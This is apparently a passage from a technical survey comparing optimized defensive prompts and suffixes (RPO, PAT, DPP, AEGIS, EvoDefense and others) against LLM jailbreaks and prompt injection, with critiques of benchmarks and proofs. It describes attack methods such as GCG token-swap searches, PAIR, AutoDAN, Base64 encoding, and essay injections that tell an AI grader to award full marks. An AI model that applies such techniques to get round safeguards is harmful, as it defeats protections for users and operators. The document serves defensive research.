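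2. For each request, the program keeps the jailbreak that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. At each of the suffix's 20 positions, it uses the gradient of the refusal loss to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens.
4. It draws 64 swaps at random from these lists, each changing one token, and computes the exact refusal loss for each, summed over the requests.
5. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and goes back to step 3. Every 50 steps it goes back to step 1, because generating new jailbreaks is expensive.

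Gradients describe small continuous changes, but tokens are discrete, so in step 3 the program represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to that list estimates how much the loss would change if another token took the position. One backward pass through the model provides these estimates for every token at every position.

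Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing all of them on 25 requests would take 16 million model runs per step. RPO's lists contain only 5,120 swaps, and testing 64 of them takes 1,600 runs.

The program still has to compute exact losses in step 4 because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of how the loss changes, which can be badly wrong for a change as large as a token swap.

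### One swap with invented numbers

Suppose the search uses only two harmful requests. For the first, with the current suffix attached, the harmful answer has a loss of 3.2 under the GCG jailbreak, 1.1 under PAIR and 2.6 under the role-play. The program keeps the PAIR version because its loss is the lowest, corresponding to a probability of about 33%. Suppose it does the same for the second request.

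The refusal now has a loss of 1.6 on the first jailbroken request and 2.4 on the second. The program tries three replacements for the suffix's seventh token.

| Seventh token | Change estimated from the gradient | Loss, request 1 | Loss, request 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current token | – | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| "sorry" | −0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| "legal" | −0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| "}]" | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

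"Sorry" has the best estimate but makes the total worse, because it hurts on the second request more than it helps on the first. The program keeps "}]", which raises the probability of the refusal from 20% to 22% on the first request and from 9% to 18% on the second. The score doesn't reward readability, so after hundreds of such swaps the suffix is usually gibberish.

The algorithm as printed has no rule for keeping the old suffix, so if all three replacements had raised the total, it would still have adopted the one that raised it least.

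### RPO against static attacks

Zhou and colleagues first tested the suffix on JailbreakBench, a benchmark with 100 harmful behaviors and ready-made jailbreaks for them. Against PAIR, the attack success rate fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. The search had used neither model, so a suffix found on one model can help another, including one with closed weights.

GCG's attack success rate fell to 0% on all six models tested. A filter that blocks improbable text also kept the rate at or below 1%, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

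RPO's advantage over simpler methods on GPT-4 is also uncertain. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without optimization, reduced PAIR's ASR to 10%. That differs from RPO's result by four behaviors out of 100, which could easily be due to chance, and Zhou and colleagues reported no error bars because of the cost of running the models.

The hand-written role-play was one of the three jailbreaks in the search, yet the suffix reduced its ASR on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%. Having a model rephrase the request beforehand reduced it to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the suffix strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, which is weaker in Vicuna because it lacks safety training. The search may also have contributed. Llama-2-7B resisted the role-play completely even without a defense, so the program probably selected that jailbreak rarely and optimized the suffix mostly against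 the other two.

HarmBench is a harder test, with 400 behaviors that include copyright infringement and requests that depend on supplied context, neither of which the 25 training instructions covered. Zhou and colleagues used six of its attacks, including four that the suffix wasn't optimized against. Of these four, TAP has an attacking model explore a tree of jailbreaks, AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks, PAP rewrites the request with persuasion techniques, and the few-shot attack has a model write new attempts from examples. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after adding the suffix.

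| Attack | In RPO's search? | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | Yes | 65.6 → 17.8 | 22.3 → 9.0 |
| PAIR | Yes | 50.3 → 32.5 | 33.8 → 31.2 |
| TAP | No | 53.6 → 37.2 | 37.6 → 35.8 |
| AutoDAN | No | 65.9 → 59.5 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Few-shot | No | 32.2 → 13.0 | 9.3 → 7.0 |
| PAP | No | 20.1 → 17.7 | 11.6 → 10.9 |
| Average | | 48.0 → 29.6 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

The suffix lowered every rate, but the averages overstate its effect. GCG accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement on GPT-4. Over the four new attacks alone, GPT-4's average fell only from 14.8% to 13.5%.

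The most worrying result is for PAIR on GPT-4, where the suffix cut ASR from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but by less than three points on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to new attacks and new behaviors, but PAIR was used on both benchmarks, so new attacks can't explain this gap. The remaining explanations are the benchmarks' different behaviors, their different judge models, or differences in the PAIR prompts. In any of these cases, the JailbreakBench result is a poor guide to how well the suffix would work on another set of requests.

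The figures also differ between versions of the work. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhou (2024) reports that RPO reduced the strongest attack's ASR on GPT-4 from 92% to 6%, and the average ASR over 20 jailbreaks on Starling-7B from 84% to 8.66%. Both papers report 6% for GPT-4 with RPO, but from very different starting points.

All these attacks were static. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, points out that researchers typically test defenses against fixed attack strings or computationally weak searches, so even the HarmBench figures may be optimistic.

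### What RPO's theory proves

The proofs don't support the claim in Zhou and colleagues' introduction that optimizing for their objective "is guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". If that claim were true, the weak results on new attacks would matter less.

The theory scores each answer from 0 to 1, with safer answers scoring higher, and defines the gain from the suffix as the defended model's score under attack minus the undefended model's.

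For known requests and a known attacker, the first proposition states that the gain is at least zero. The reasoning is simple: a developer who can choose any suffix, including one that does nothing, can always do at least as well as having no suffix. But this allows a gain of exactly zero. It also assumes that the developer finds the best suffix, and a search that tries 64 random swaps per step can't promise that. (In the printed formula, the maximum and the minimum both range over the attacker's prompts, which makes the gain always zero. The maximum is presumably meant to range over suffixes.)

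A lemma then extends the result to new requests of the same kind. With 25 training requests and 95% confidence, its allowance for error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\cdot 25}}\approx 0.24,$$

or 24 percentage points. Even this is too generous to RPO. The proof assumes that replacing one training request changes only that request's score. RPO fits a single suffix to all 25 requests together, so replacing one could change the suffix and with it every score.

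The theorem for new requests and a new attacker, numbered 3.4, has a more serious problem. Writing $G$ for the gain, $\tau$ for the attacker used in the search and $\zeta$ for the new one, it gives the bound

$$G_{\text{new}}(\zeta)\;\ge\; G_{\text{train}}(\tau)-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}+n\,p_{\zeta,\tau},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of training requests and $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the old one on a given request. Because the last term is added, the guaranteed gain rises as the new attacker gets stronger. Zhou and colleagues interpret the term the other way, writing that a high $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ may mean a greater loss of effectiveness.

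In the November 2024 version, which carries the NeurIPS footer, the plus sign also appears in the preceding proposition and in that proposition's proof in the appendix, so it isn't a stray misprint.

It comes from how the theory defines the gain against a new attacker: the defended model's score against the old attacker minus the undefended model's score against the new one. This leaves out the defended model's score against the new attacker, which is what a developer wants to know.

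For example, suppose the undefended model scores 0.4 against the old attacker and 0.1 against a stronger new one, and the suffix raises these scores to 0.9 and 0.2. The real gain against the new attacker is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, but the theory's definition gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is larger than the gain of 0.5 against the old attacker. The defense looks better only because the new attacker does more damage to the undefended model.

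The proof has two further errors. One step replaces the difference in strength between the attackers with a count of the requests on which the new one is stronger. This step fails when the new attacker is weaker on enough requests, because the difference is then negative and a count can't be. The theorem also multiplies $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ by $n$, although the expected value of a yes-or-no indicator is the probability of yes. With 25 requests and a probability of one half, the last term adds 12.5 to a gain that can't exceed 1.

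The theorem would still be false if the plus became a minus and the factor $n$ were dropped, though it would then match the paper's interpretation. The probability $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ compares the two attackers on the undefended model. Suppose both always succeed there, so neither is ever stronger and $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ is zero. Suppose also that the new attacker has found a way around this particular suffix, so the suffix always stops the old attacker and never stops the new one. The corrected bound would still guarantee nearly the full gain against the new attacker, when the real gain is zero.

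In the conference proceedings abstract, Zhou and colleagues say that both theory and experiments show better robustness to unknown jailbreaks, but only the experiments are evidence for this.

### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT optimizes an attack string and a defensive prefix against each other. Mo and colleagues use one 20-token attack string for all 25 harmful prompts, while RPO selects a jailbreak for each request. In each of 100 rounds, the program first changes a token of the attack string to make harmful answers more likely, then changes a token of the prefix to make refusals more likely against the new attack string. Both updates use gradients to rank possible token swaps and then compute the exact loss for 512 of them. PAT's attack changes every round, whereas RPO refreshes its jailbreaks every 50 steps. However, PAT's search includes only this one type of attack.

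PAT also includes harmless requests in its loss. The prefix $d$ minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{harmless}}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}(d),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to give a reference answer to harmless questions, and the second is low when the model is likely to refuse jailbroken requests. In each round, the program draws a new sample from the pool of harmless questions.

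As in any weighted sum, the weight $\alpha$ sets how much damage to harmless answers the developer will accept for more reliable refusals.

The printed algorithm uses the gradient of the refusal loss alone to rank the token swaps it samples from. It uses the harmless term only to compare the sampled swaps. The term can therefore rule out a swap that damages answers to harmless questions, but it doesn't guide the search toward tokens that would improve those answers.

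On Vicuna-7B, Mo and colleagues found that a smaller $\alpha$ made the model more robust and less useful, as the formula implies. Lengthening the prefix also brought the ASR close to zero, but very long prefixes seemed to hurt the model's general knowledge.

### PAT against static attacks

Mo and colleagues tested PAT with five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and TAP. Average ASR fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna, PAIR's ASR fell from 79% to 1%, even though PAT had been optimized only against a GCG-style string.

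The Llama-2 result says little about the value of optimization, because every defense except a simple text filter did well there. A hand-written safety prompt reached 1.4%, and SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks its next tokens, tied with PAT at 0.8%. PAT's lead was clearer on Vicuna, where SafeDecoding reached 4.2% and the safety prompt had no effect. (The safety prompt's ASR was identical to that of the undefended model for all five attacks. That would be a remarkable coincidence for separately measured rates, so the comparison with that baseline is doubtful.)

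The scoring also favors methods like PAT. For three of the attacks, including GCG, an attempt counted as successful only if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". PAT's loss directly rewards refusals that contain such phrases, so the test partly measures how well the optimization met its own objective. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

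PAT's training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, AdvBench. RPO was tested on different benchmarks from the one it was trained on, and its results were much weaker on HarmBench than on JailbreakBench. PAT may also do worse on requests from outside AdvBench.

The final ASRs of RPO and PAT can't be compared directly because the tests differed. PAIR had an ASR of 4% on undefended Llama-2-7B in Zhou and colleagues' JailbreakBench test and 60% in Mo and colleagues' test. Mixtral wrote the attacks in the first test and GPT-4 wrote them in the second, and the requests and grading differed too. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of AutoDAN that evolves hand-written jailbreaks, whereas Mo and colleagues tested a different attack with the same name, which uses gradients to write readable text.

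### Effects on harmless requests

Both papers report scores on MT-Bench, which grades answers in multi-turn conversations out of 10. Score changes within each paper are more informative than differences between the papers.

| Model | RPO, before → after | PAT, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna (13B for RPO, 7B for PAT) | 6.57 → 5.96 | 6.55 → 6.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.18 → 6.05 | 6.75 → 6.78 |
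| GPT-3.5 | 8.32 → 7.81 | 8.39 → 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 → 9.20 | 9.32 → 8.77 |

PAT did not harm usefulness on the two open models, where Mo and colleagues optimized a separate prefix for each. RPO lowered scores on every model, including the one used in its search. This fits the idea that including harmless requests in the loss protects usefulness, but the methods differ in other ways, and neither paper tests PAT without them.

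The protection didn't fully transfer to GPT-4, where PAT lost 0.55 points and RPO lost 0.12. PAT's harmless term measured answers from Vicuna models, so it couldn't capture damage specific to GPT-4.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed little except on GPT-3.5, where PAT's prefix lowered the score from 64.6 to 60.8.

Neither paper gives a refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhou and colleagues report that RPO causes no unnecessary refusals even though its search used only harmful instructions. They suggest that the suffix strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. That may be right, but MT-Bench and MMLU weren't designed to test it.

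### Transfer to closed models

To defend a closed model, the developer has to run either search on an open model and hope the text also works on the closed one. RPO's suffix was optimized on Llama-2-7B alone. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mo and colleagues looked for a prefix that suits more than one model by summing the losses and gradients of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. This requires models that share a tokenizer.

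PAT's prefix transferred well in the paper's tests. The average ASR over the five attacks fell from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. But simpler defenses came close on GPT-4, where PAIR succeeded 2% of the time with PAT, 4% with the hand-written safety prompt, and 3% with SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a request.

PAT's advantage over the safety prompt there was less about extra security than about preserving the quality of answers to ordinary requests. The safety prompt reduced GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 6.28, while PAT reduced it to 8.77.

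Among open models, the prefix worked best on the model it was optimized on, but it also transferred well to others. A prefix optimized on Llama-3-8B reduced GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%.

### Cost and readability

Once the search is over, both defenses need little extra computation. One adds 20 tokens to each request and the other adds 15, while SmoothLLM has to run the model several times per request.

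A small team can run the search. Zhou and colleagues ran RPO on a single A100 graphics processor in a few hours, using about an eighth of the compute needed to optimize a GCG attack string. They think it takes less because the model already tends to refuse. With the settings in the two papers, RPO tests about 32,000 candidate suffixes, and PAT tests about 51,000 prefixes and as many attack strings. RPO also has to generate new GCG and PAIR jailbreaks about ten times, so these counts don't show which search takes more compute overall.

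When a defensive suffix is unreadable, the model's responses sometimes include comments about it, which confuse users and reveal that the message contains hidden text. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the response answered a question about cats rubbing against people's legs but also included a remark that the latter part of the message seemed to contain a typographical error. Zhou and colleagues found that this happens mainly with short messages. They suggest adding the suffix only to long ones, since stronger attacks tend to lengthen the input, but that would leave short jailbreaks undefended.

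Mo and colleagues conjecture that a gibberish prefix works better across languages and encodings than one in plain English. On GPT-3.5, their prefix reduced the ASR of harmful requests encoded in Base64 from 32% to 2%, while the hand-written safety prompt reduced it only to 13%. They didn't compare their prefix with a readable one optimized in the same way, so the benefit may come from the optimization rather than the gibberish.

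The bigger problem for a developer is that nobody can tell from reading such a string which requests it covers, or whether it will also block a legitimate question about medicines. If the policy changes, the developer can't edit the string by hand and has to run the search again with new examples.

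## Searching for safety instructions in readable language

A search can avoid gibberish by changing the defensive text a word or a sentence at a time. The new wording comes from a language model or a list of synonyms, and the search keeps the versions that score best. Because the wording doesn't come from gradients, the developer needs less access to the target model, and some of these methods need only its answers.

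### How Defensive Prompt Patch evolves a sentence

Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), by Xiong and colleagues, evolves a defensive suffix using the genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, the attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, recombines and alters the best ones, and repeats.

1. The developer writes a seed sentence, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times without changing its meaning or length.
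2. The program scores every version on one harmful and one harmless request. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probability of a refusal and the log-probability of a good answer to the harmless request.
3. It keeps the top tenth unchanged and picks parents from the high-scoring versions.
4. It gives each word the average score of the versions that contain it, then replaces some words with synonyms, favoring synonyms with high scores. It goes through steps 2 to 4 five times.
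5. It cuts pairs of parents into pieces and exchanges some of the pieces. Now and then GPT-4 rewrites the result.
6. After 100 rounds of this, it moves on to the next pair of requests and takes the population along.

Xiong and colleagues classify DPP as a gradient-based method in one of their tables, but the algorithm doesn't use gradients at any step. It does need the target model's token probabilities.

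The weights strongly influence what kind of sentence the search selects. Suppose suffix A gives the refusal a log-probability of −6 and the good answer −40, while suffix B gives them −9 and −39. B scores higher (−399 to −406) if helpfulness is weighted ten times as much as refusal, and A scores higher (−100 to −129) if the weights are reversed.

For Llama-2, the search weighted helpfulness ten times as heavily as refusal, and the best suffix was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," which doesn't mention safety. For Mistral, the weighting was reversed, and the best suffix was an instruction to apologize for queries about "defective components". Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, but the change in weighting alone could have produced it.

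### DPP against other defensive prompts

Xiong and colleagues tested the Llama-2 suffix against six static attacks. They measured usefulness by the AlpacaEval win rate, the percentage of the model's answers that a grader prefers to those of an older reference model. The table also shows results for two of the six attacks separately. The in-context attack puts examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the request.

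| Defense on Llama-2-7B | Average ASR | In-context attack | AutoDAN | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 51.5% | 69% | 64% | 81.37 |
| RPO | 16.8% | 42% | 28% | 79.23 |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.0% | 2% | 52% | 34.29 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 29% | 0% | 64.84 |
| DPP | 3.8% | 0% | 10% | 82.98 |

DPP has the lowest average ASR and the highest win rate, but its average ASR is lower than Self-Reminder's only because of the in-context attack. Without that attack, Self-Reminder would average 1.8% and DPP 4.6%. DPP's clearer advantage is that it didn't make the answers worse.

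That advantage depends on the seed, though. Two other seeds gave suffixes with average ASRs of 4.3% and 2.5%, so the security result is fairly stable, but their win rates were only 74.63 and 70.65, well below the undefended model's 81.37. The main comparison uses the suffix with the highest win rate of the three, and the average over all three is 76.09. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a poor seed leads to a poor result.

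One of these other suffixes tells Llama-2 to "stay alert" and avoid harmful or misleading content, in nearly the same words as Self-Reminder. It had an ASR of 2.5% and a win rate of 70.65, compared with 6.3% and 64.84 for Self-Reminder. If the search did start from that reminder, this comparison is the paper's best evidence that evolving the wording helps, because little else changed.

Position also mattered. With three seeds each, suffixes averaged 6% against GCG and prefixes 13%, and the suffixes had a slightly higher win rate.

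On Mistral-7B, DPP reduced the average ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, compared with 22.2% for Goal Prioritization and 48.2% for Self-Reminder. This time the win rate fell from 90.31 to 75.06. The 2.0% is also hard to trust, because the suffix requires an apology and the keyword test counts any answer containing one as a refusal.

The same test can overstate how vulnerable an undefended model is. Base64 requests had an ASR of 99% on undefended Llama-2-7B, but the test also counts a confused reply as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase.

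RPO's workshop paper reported an average ASR of 8.66% on Starling-7B. But when Xiong and colleagues tested the suffix that RPO's developers had released for that model as part of their comparison, GCG still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 100%, and AutoDAN 98%, down from 99%.

### Overlap between training and test requests

DPP's training requests and most of its test requests come from the 520 in AdvBench, and the two sets probably overlap. The GCG, Base64 and AutoDAN tests used the first 100 requests, and the search used a sample of 100 that Xiong and colleagues don't identify. About 19 of the sampled requests would also be in the tests if the sample was drawn at random, and all of them would be if it was the first 100 again.

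Overlap matters less for a single short sentence than for a long prompt that could list particular topics, but it still means the main table can't show how the suffix handles new kinds of request. To test this, Xiong and colleagues used ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. None of them worked on Llama-2 even without a defense, so the test couldn't measure the suffix's effect there. On Mistral, DPP cut the ASR from 41% to 1%. Goal Prioritization also reached 1%, and Self-Reminder reached 8%. The jailbreaks had been built for Vicuna-13B, so this was an easier test than attacks built for Mistral.

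The formula also scores refusals of jailbroken requests, while the training set pairs AdvBench's plain requests with Llama-2's refusals. If the search used those requests unmodified, it optimized the suffix on requests that Llama-2 already refuses, and any resistance to jailbreaks was a side effect.

### AEGIS: evolving attacks and defenses in turn

A search that includes an attacker addresses this weakness. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) evolves attack prompts and defense prompts in turn, using only the models' outputs. RPO and PAT also include an attacker, but they need gradients.

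The task is grading student essays with a language model. A student may attempt a prompt injection by hiding an instruction in the essay that tells the grader to give full marks. The defense is a prompt used to make a model check the text for such attempts. In each of eight rounds, the program first improves the attacks against the best current defense, then improves the defense against the best attack.

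Both sides use the same kind of reflective optimizer. It stores earlier advice and shows it to the rewriting model so the model doesn't keep making the same suggestion.

The attack score gives half its weight to escaping detection and half to the gain in marks, measured as

$$\Delta=\frac{S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{benign}}}{S_{\max}-S_{\text{benign}}}.$$

If an essay deserves 6 out of 10 and the injection raises its score to 9, the gain is 0.75, because the attack added three of the four marks still available. The defense score averages the share of attacks detected and the share of clean essays passed. For each prompt, the program requests separate advice on missed attacks and on false alarms.

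Liu and colleagues ran the search with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 essays written by GPT. They then tested the result on real submissions from a university course, 143 with injections and 100 without.

| Detection method | Attacks detected | Clean essays passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-written prompt | 64% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 54% | 73% |
| Llama Guard | 61% | 81% |
| AEGIS, after 8 rounds | 84% | 89% |

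AEGIS caught about 29 more essays with injections than the hand-written prompt did, and wrongly flagged two more clean essays. The injections had all gone undetected in the course, where the essays received full marks. The hand-written prompt is a modified version of one associated with that course, so the choice of test cases may have put it at a disadvantage.

With the starting prompt, the model checked whether the essay stayed on topic and caught only 8% of attacks. The first round raised this to 68%, and the other seven added 16 points. The hand-written prompt shows that a person could have achieved much of the first gain by simply telling the model to look for attempts to influence the grade, so the later rounds are better evidence that the search is useful.

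The prompt didn't transfer reliably to other models. It caught 98% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% on the smaller Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. Four rounds of search on Flash-Lite produced a prompt that caught 89% of attacks but passed only 81% of clean essays. A developer who changes models should therefore expect to repeat the search.

The method could be adapted to jailbreaks with few changes. The attacker would look for wording that obtains a harmful answer, and the defense would be scored on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also found that when they trained the defense against a fixed set of attacks, it overfitted and detected fewer new attacks, which would probably happen with jailbreaks too.

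The detection rates don't carry over to chatbots, because attacks are easier to detect in grading. A student has no legitimate reason to tell the grader what mark to give, so the detector can treat every such instruction as an attack. A user's message to a chatbot normally contains instructions, and the model has to judge whether following them would cause harm. The final defense was also tested only on the students' existing injections, not on new attacks evolved against it.

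Automatic search has also beaten hand-written defenses for agents. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the strongest evolved defense cut the attack success rate of indirect prompt injection to 1.0%, compared with 12.8% for the best hand-written one. Direct injection still succeeded 15.4% of the time. Some versions of this defense include rules that check the agent's actions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better prompt text.

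### Evolving a task prompt for accuracy and security

DPP and AEGIS optimize text used only for defense, but many developers use one system prompt for both defense and the application's task. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) evolves such prompts for both purposes. Its program writes variants of a simple task prompt and keeps those that score best on one objective among variants that score nearly the same on the other. One model then reviews harmful requests that succeeded and suggests improvements, while another does the same for mistakes on the task. Finally, the program merges pairs of prompts.

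The program improves one objective until the gains stop, then switches to the other. On an animal classification task, this produced a pool of prompts with an average combined score of 0.843. Switching objectives after every rewrite gave 0.516, and optimizing each objective separately before merging gave 0.681. On an easier sentiment task, the order made almost no difference.

The search took about 12,000 model calls, with GPT-3.5 as the main model. Sinha and colleagues ran the final tests on 50 examples of each task and 150 harmful requests from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. The results for a spelling task show that security and task performance can conflict. With the most secure of the top five prompts, the model resisted 93.3% of harmful requests and solved 61% of the examples. With the least secure, it resisted 79.3% and solved 69%.

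On other tasks, accuracy and safety hardly conflicted. With PromptBreeder, which optimized only for accuracy, the model solved all the animal examples and still resisted 96% of harmful requests, probably because these tasks are narrow. A prompt that tells the model to return only "positive" or "negative" leaves little room for instructions on making a weapon. Developers of narrow applications can use such restrictions, but a general assistant has to give open-ended answers.

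The test also does not measure over-refusal. The model that suggests security improvements counts any stock refusal as safe, and the task examples contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

For general assistants, the obvious experiment is to give a reflective optimizer such as GEPA both jailbroken requests and borderline harmless ones, and have it reduce how often the assistant answers the former and refuses the latter. No published study seems to have done exactly this. The closest is the comparison of CAPO and GEPA on a mathematics chatbot, which used plain harmful requests instead of jailbroken ones.

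The model that rewrites the prompts may refuse to do so. Xiong and colleagues found that Self-Reminder's optimizer worked poorly with Llama-2-7B because the model often declined to improve the defensive prompt. Reading failed jailbreak defenses exposes a rewriting model to a lot of harmful text, so developers should check that its refusals aren't ending up in the candidate prompts.

### Choosing among ready-made prompts

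A developer can also write the safety instructions by hand and use the search to choose which ones to include. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) does this for Mistral-7B with four short instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, each of which can be on or off. A classifier can also replace answers it flags as harmful with a fixed refusal. The classifier is either off or set to one of two thresholds, so there are $2^4\times 3=48$ possible settings.

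Abdulkadir tested the full grid on 50 malware requests, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 benign requests. He then searched the same settings with Optuna, a standard program for tuning software. The score weighted each ASR at 0.4. Response time and the share of benign requests whose answers the classifier flagged as harmful each had a weight of 0.1. Optuna tried 24 settings on ten requests of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 150 requests.

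Optuna found settings about as good as the best in the grid in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir also reports an order of magnitude fewer evaluations, but this is true only if the retests are excluded. The grid needed 7,200 answers, while Optuna needed 720 for its trials and another 750 for the retests, so the total saving was about a factor of five. That is useful, though with only 48 settings, many developers could run the full grid.

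The safety gain was small at best. Without any defense, the jailbreak ASR was 98%. With safety instructions alone, it stayed between 96% and 100% for every combination, and no setting with the classifier brought it below 88%. The malware ASR fell from 48% to 38%, but that drop came from the filter, without any safety instructions. With 50 requests, a ten-point difference could also be due to chance.

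The measurements have a more basic problem, because the same classifier filtered and graded the answers. The "mild" setting replaced every answer with an estimated probability of harm of 0.5 or more, while the "strict" setting replaced only those at 0.8 or more, so the names are reversed. If grading also used a cutoff of 0.5, every answer that passed the mild filter would count as harmless, and the jailbreak ASR should have been close to zero. It was 88% or 90% in all 16 mild settings.

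The classifier probably reads the request together with the answer and flags the exchange because the request is harmful, even when the answer is a fixed refusal. That would also explain why the rate hardly changed with the instructions. If so, the figures can't show whether the safety instructions worked, since the classifier may have counted the model's own refusals as successful attacks. Abdulkadir names the double use of the classifier as a limitation and recommends a separate judge.

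d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, search over three ready-made system prompts together with decoding settings such as temperature, which control how the model picks its next token. The search reduced harmful answers from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, and made its answers more relevant to the request. But the evaluation used only two harmful prompts, with a separate search for each, so every result comes from the prompt that the search had optimized for.

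The repetition penalty, not the system prompt, was the most influential setting, and the best results came from values that encouraged the model to repeat itself. The measure that d'Aloisio and colleagues used tends to favor settings with many possible values, so it may understate the effect of the system prompt, which had only three options. Either way, the experiment gives a developer little reason to prefer one safety prompt over another.

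### EvoDefense: a new prompt after each failure

All these searches produce a fixed text before release. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a defensive prompt when a suspicious request arrives. A classifier sends safe requests straight to the target model and unsafe ones to a small guard model, which writes a summary of the task, a list of its risky elements and guidelines for the response. Another model grades the target's answer from 1 to 10, and if the grade is too low, the guard model writes a new prompt with the recent failures as input.

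The developers also trained the guard model on pairs of defensive prompts where one had led to a safer answer than the other. The system therefore optimizes both each prompt and the model that writes it, without changing the target model's weights.

On Qwen-7B, one defensive prompt cut the ASR of static PAIR attacks from 41.9% to 8.1%, and a second attempt cut it to 2.8%. Further attempts made little difference, with an ASR of 2.2% after five and 3.4% after ten. On GPT-5-chat, a single attempt reduced PAIR's ASR from 13.1% to 2.2%, while the win rate on ordinary questions dropped by only 2.4 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the ASR from 30.6% to 6.3%, and the win rate dropped by only 0.8 points.

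It is unclear how much of this comes from better prompt wording. Li and colleagues designed the defensive prompt so that the target model can answer without seeing the original request, which may remove the jailbreak wording. A plain summary of the request might then work about as well as an optimized prompt. The small loss on ordinary questions also depends on the classifier, because requests it labels safe never receive a defensive prompt.

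### What readable text makes possible

The main benefit of readable text is that someone can review it before release. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes an optimized question-answering prompt whose most important rule is "never return an empty response" and which tells the model to give its best guess even when unsure. This makes sense for a test that gives no points for empty responses. In a customer service bot, a reviewer would want to add an exception for requests the model should refuse.

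Reviewers can also catch overly broad rules. By the fourth round, the detection prompt in AEGIS instructed the model to report an injection if the writer's intent was at all uncertain. A teacher who reads this rule can expect false alarms on honest essays and decide whether to accept them. A less serious flaw is an instruction that makes no sense for the task, as in one of the security prompts from Sinha and colleagues, which instructs a model answering questions about the colors of objects to "treat all objects and colors equally and with respect."

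A readable prompt is also easier to edit. If a company decides to let its chatbot discuss medicine doses with nurses, someone can add a sentence that allows it. The edited prompt still needs testing, because small changes in wording can shift the ASR by several points, as happened with the variants of Goal Prioritization.

Some search methods work through an API, the interface through which developers send text to a hosted model, but readability isn't the reason, because developers can send a gibberish suffix as easily as a sentence. AEGIS needs only the model's outputs, so unlike RPO and PAT, it can optimize the prompt on the closed model that will use it. This matters because its transfer results were uneven. DPP falls in between because its prompt is readable but its score requires token probabilities.

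Being readable doesn't make a defense robust. Xiong and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. DPP scored 57 and RPO 8,781, but the hand-written Self-Reminder scored 298, higher than DPP. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure clarity very well, and it doesn't show which attacks a text will stop.

A readable prompt can still work for unclear reasons. DPP's suffix for Llama-2 politely requests a thorough response, which doesn't explain why it stopped most of the attacks. Perhaps almost any sentence after the user's message would have disrupted attack strings built without one. The comparison by Xiong and colleagues doesn't include an unrelated sentence of the same length, which would have tested this.

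A reviewer can also miss a serious problem in text that seems sensible. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score, they required each prompt to keep all the information needed for the task and not to contradict it. A reviewer checking those prompts for mistakes would have found only irrelevant trivia, yet that trivia made accuracy collapse. Attackers who extract a readable defense can also study it as easily as a reviewer can, and if it lists the manipulations to watch for, they can see which ones are missing.

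## Optimizing prompt embeddings and adapting the prompt to each request

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A developer with access to the model can train these numbers directly while keeping the model's weights fixed. The resulting sequence of vectors is called a soft prompt. Because the numbers can change by arbitrarily small amounts, the developer can use ordinary gradient descent instead of the token-by-token swaps used in RPO and PAT.

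The first of these methods trains one soft prompt for all requests. Later ones compute new vectors, or new wording, for each message.

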